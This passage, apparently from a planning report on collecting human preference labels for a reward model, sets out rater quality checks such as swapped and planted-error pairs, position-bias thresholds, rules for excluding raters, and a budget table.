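- Two pairs from the first session reappear in the second with the sides swapped, and two reappear in the original order.
- Two pairs contain a good answer and a copy with a clear error added in the last third. The copy is on the left in one pair and on the right in the other.
- Two pairs contain identical answers.

Each rater makes 48 comparisons, for a total of 12,000. At two minutes per comparison, the two sessions last 44 and 52 minutes. One in ten of the 10,000 ordinary comparisons also ends with a question about the later part of an answer.

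With each label, the page should record:

- the rater, the pair, the side of each answer and the width of the window
- when both answers became visible, when each ending appeared on the screen and which answer was visible last
- the choice, the key or button used and the time of the click
- the place in the session, the previous choice and the number of distressing prompts among the last ten.

The team can use the gap between sessions to check the first 5,000 labels and fix the page. If a fifth of the labels are ties and raters' habits vary by about 10 percentage points, the share of right-hand choices will have a margin of error of about 2 points after the first session and about 1.6 after the second. The thresholds below are practical judgments based on such margins, not established standards.

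| Check | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for one side, all pairs | 52% to 55% | Keep the labels, fit a position term and look for a cause |
| Choices for one side, all pairs | Above 55% | Stop and change the page |
| Choices for one side, closest fifth of pairs | Above 55% | Fit a separate position term for close pairs |
| One rater's choices for one side | 25 or more of 32, ties excluded | Check the rater's timings and planted errors |
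| Changes of mind on swapped pairs | 6 points more than on unswapped pairs | Look for raters who lean in opposite directions |
| Planted errors | Missed in both pairs | Retrain the rater and check earlier labels |
| Identical answers | A side chosen both times | Explain ties again and check for a side habit |

Even an overall share of 55% could reflect a serious bias, because raters could be choosing one side 75% of the time on the closest fifth of pairs and showing no bias on the rest. The threshold for individual raters is high because chance alone produces uneven splits. Fewer than one in 250 unbiased raters would be expected to choose the same side in at least 25 of 32 cases.

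If the team decides that a rater wasn't reading, it should remove all of that rater's labels, because removing only the choices on the favoured side would create a new bias. A replacement rater should see the same pairs in the same order, to keep the two orders balanced. Some loss is normal. For example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments for reasons such as failed attention checks. At that rate, a team that needs 10,000 usable labels should collect about 11,800.

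Wu found that the finished reward model's accuracy barely changes when a modest share of labels is wrong, so measuring that accuracy can't replace these checks.

The two-minute estimate assumes answers as long as PreferRead's and reading at about a third of a second per word. Shi and colleagues paid participants £6 for about half an hour, or £12 an hour. At that rate, the plan would cost:

| Item | Hours | Cost |
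|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary labels | 333 | £4,000 |
| 1,000 repeated pairs | 33 | £400 |
| 500 pairs with a planted error | 17 | £200 |
| 500 pairs of identical answers | 17 | £200 |
| 1,000 reading questions | 6 | £67 |
| 15 minutes' training for 200 more raters | 50 | £600 |
| Total added | 122 | £1,467 (37%) |

These figures leave out platform fees and the time needed to build the page. Longer answers would raise the cost of everything except the training and the reading questions. The ordinary labels alone would cost £10,400 if each pair took 5.2 minutes, as it did for the 450-word stories.

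The training cost assumes that the developer would otherwise hire 50 raters. Hiring only 50 would save £600 but increase the final margin of error for the shared side preference from 1.6 to about 3 points. If money is short, the identical pairs are the first thing to cut, because the ordinary labels already measure a shared bias. Random sides, equal keys, separate task orders and complete records should stay, since they cost very little and the team can't add them after collecting the labels.
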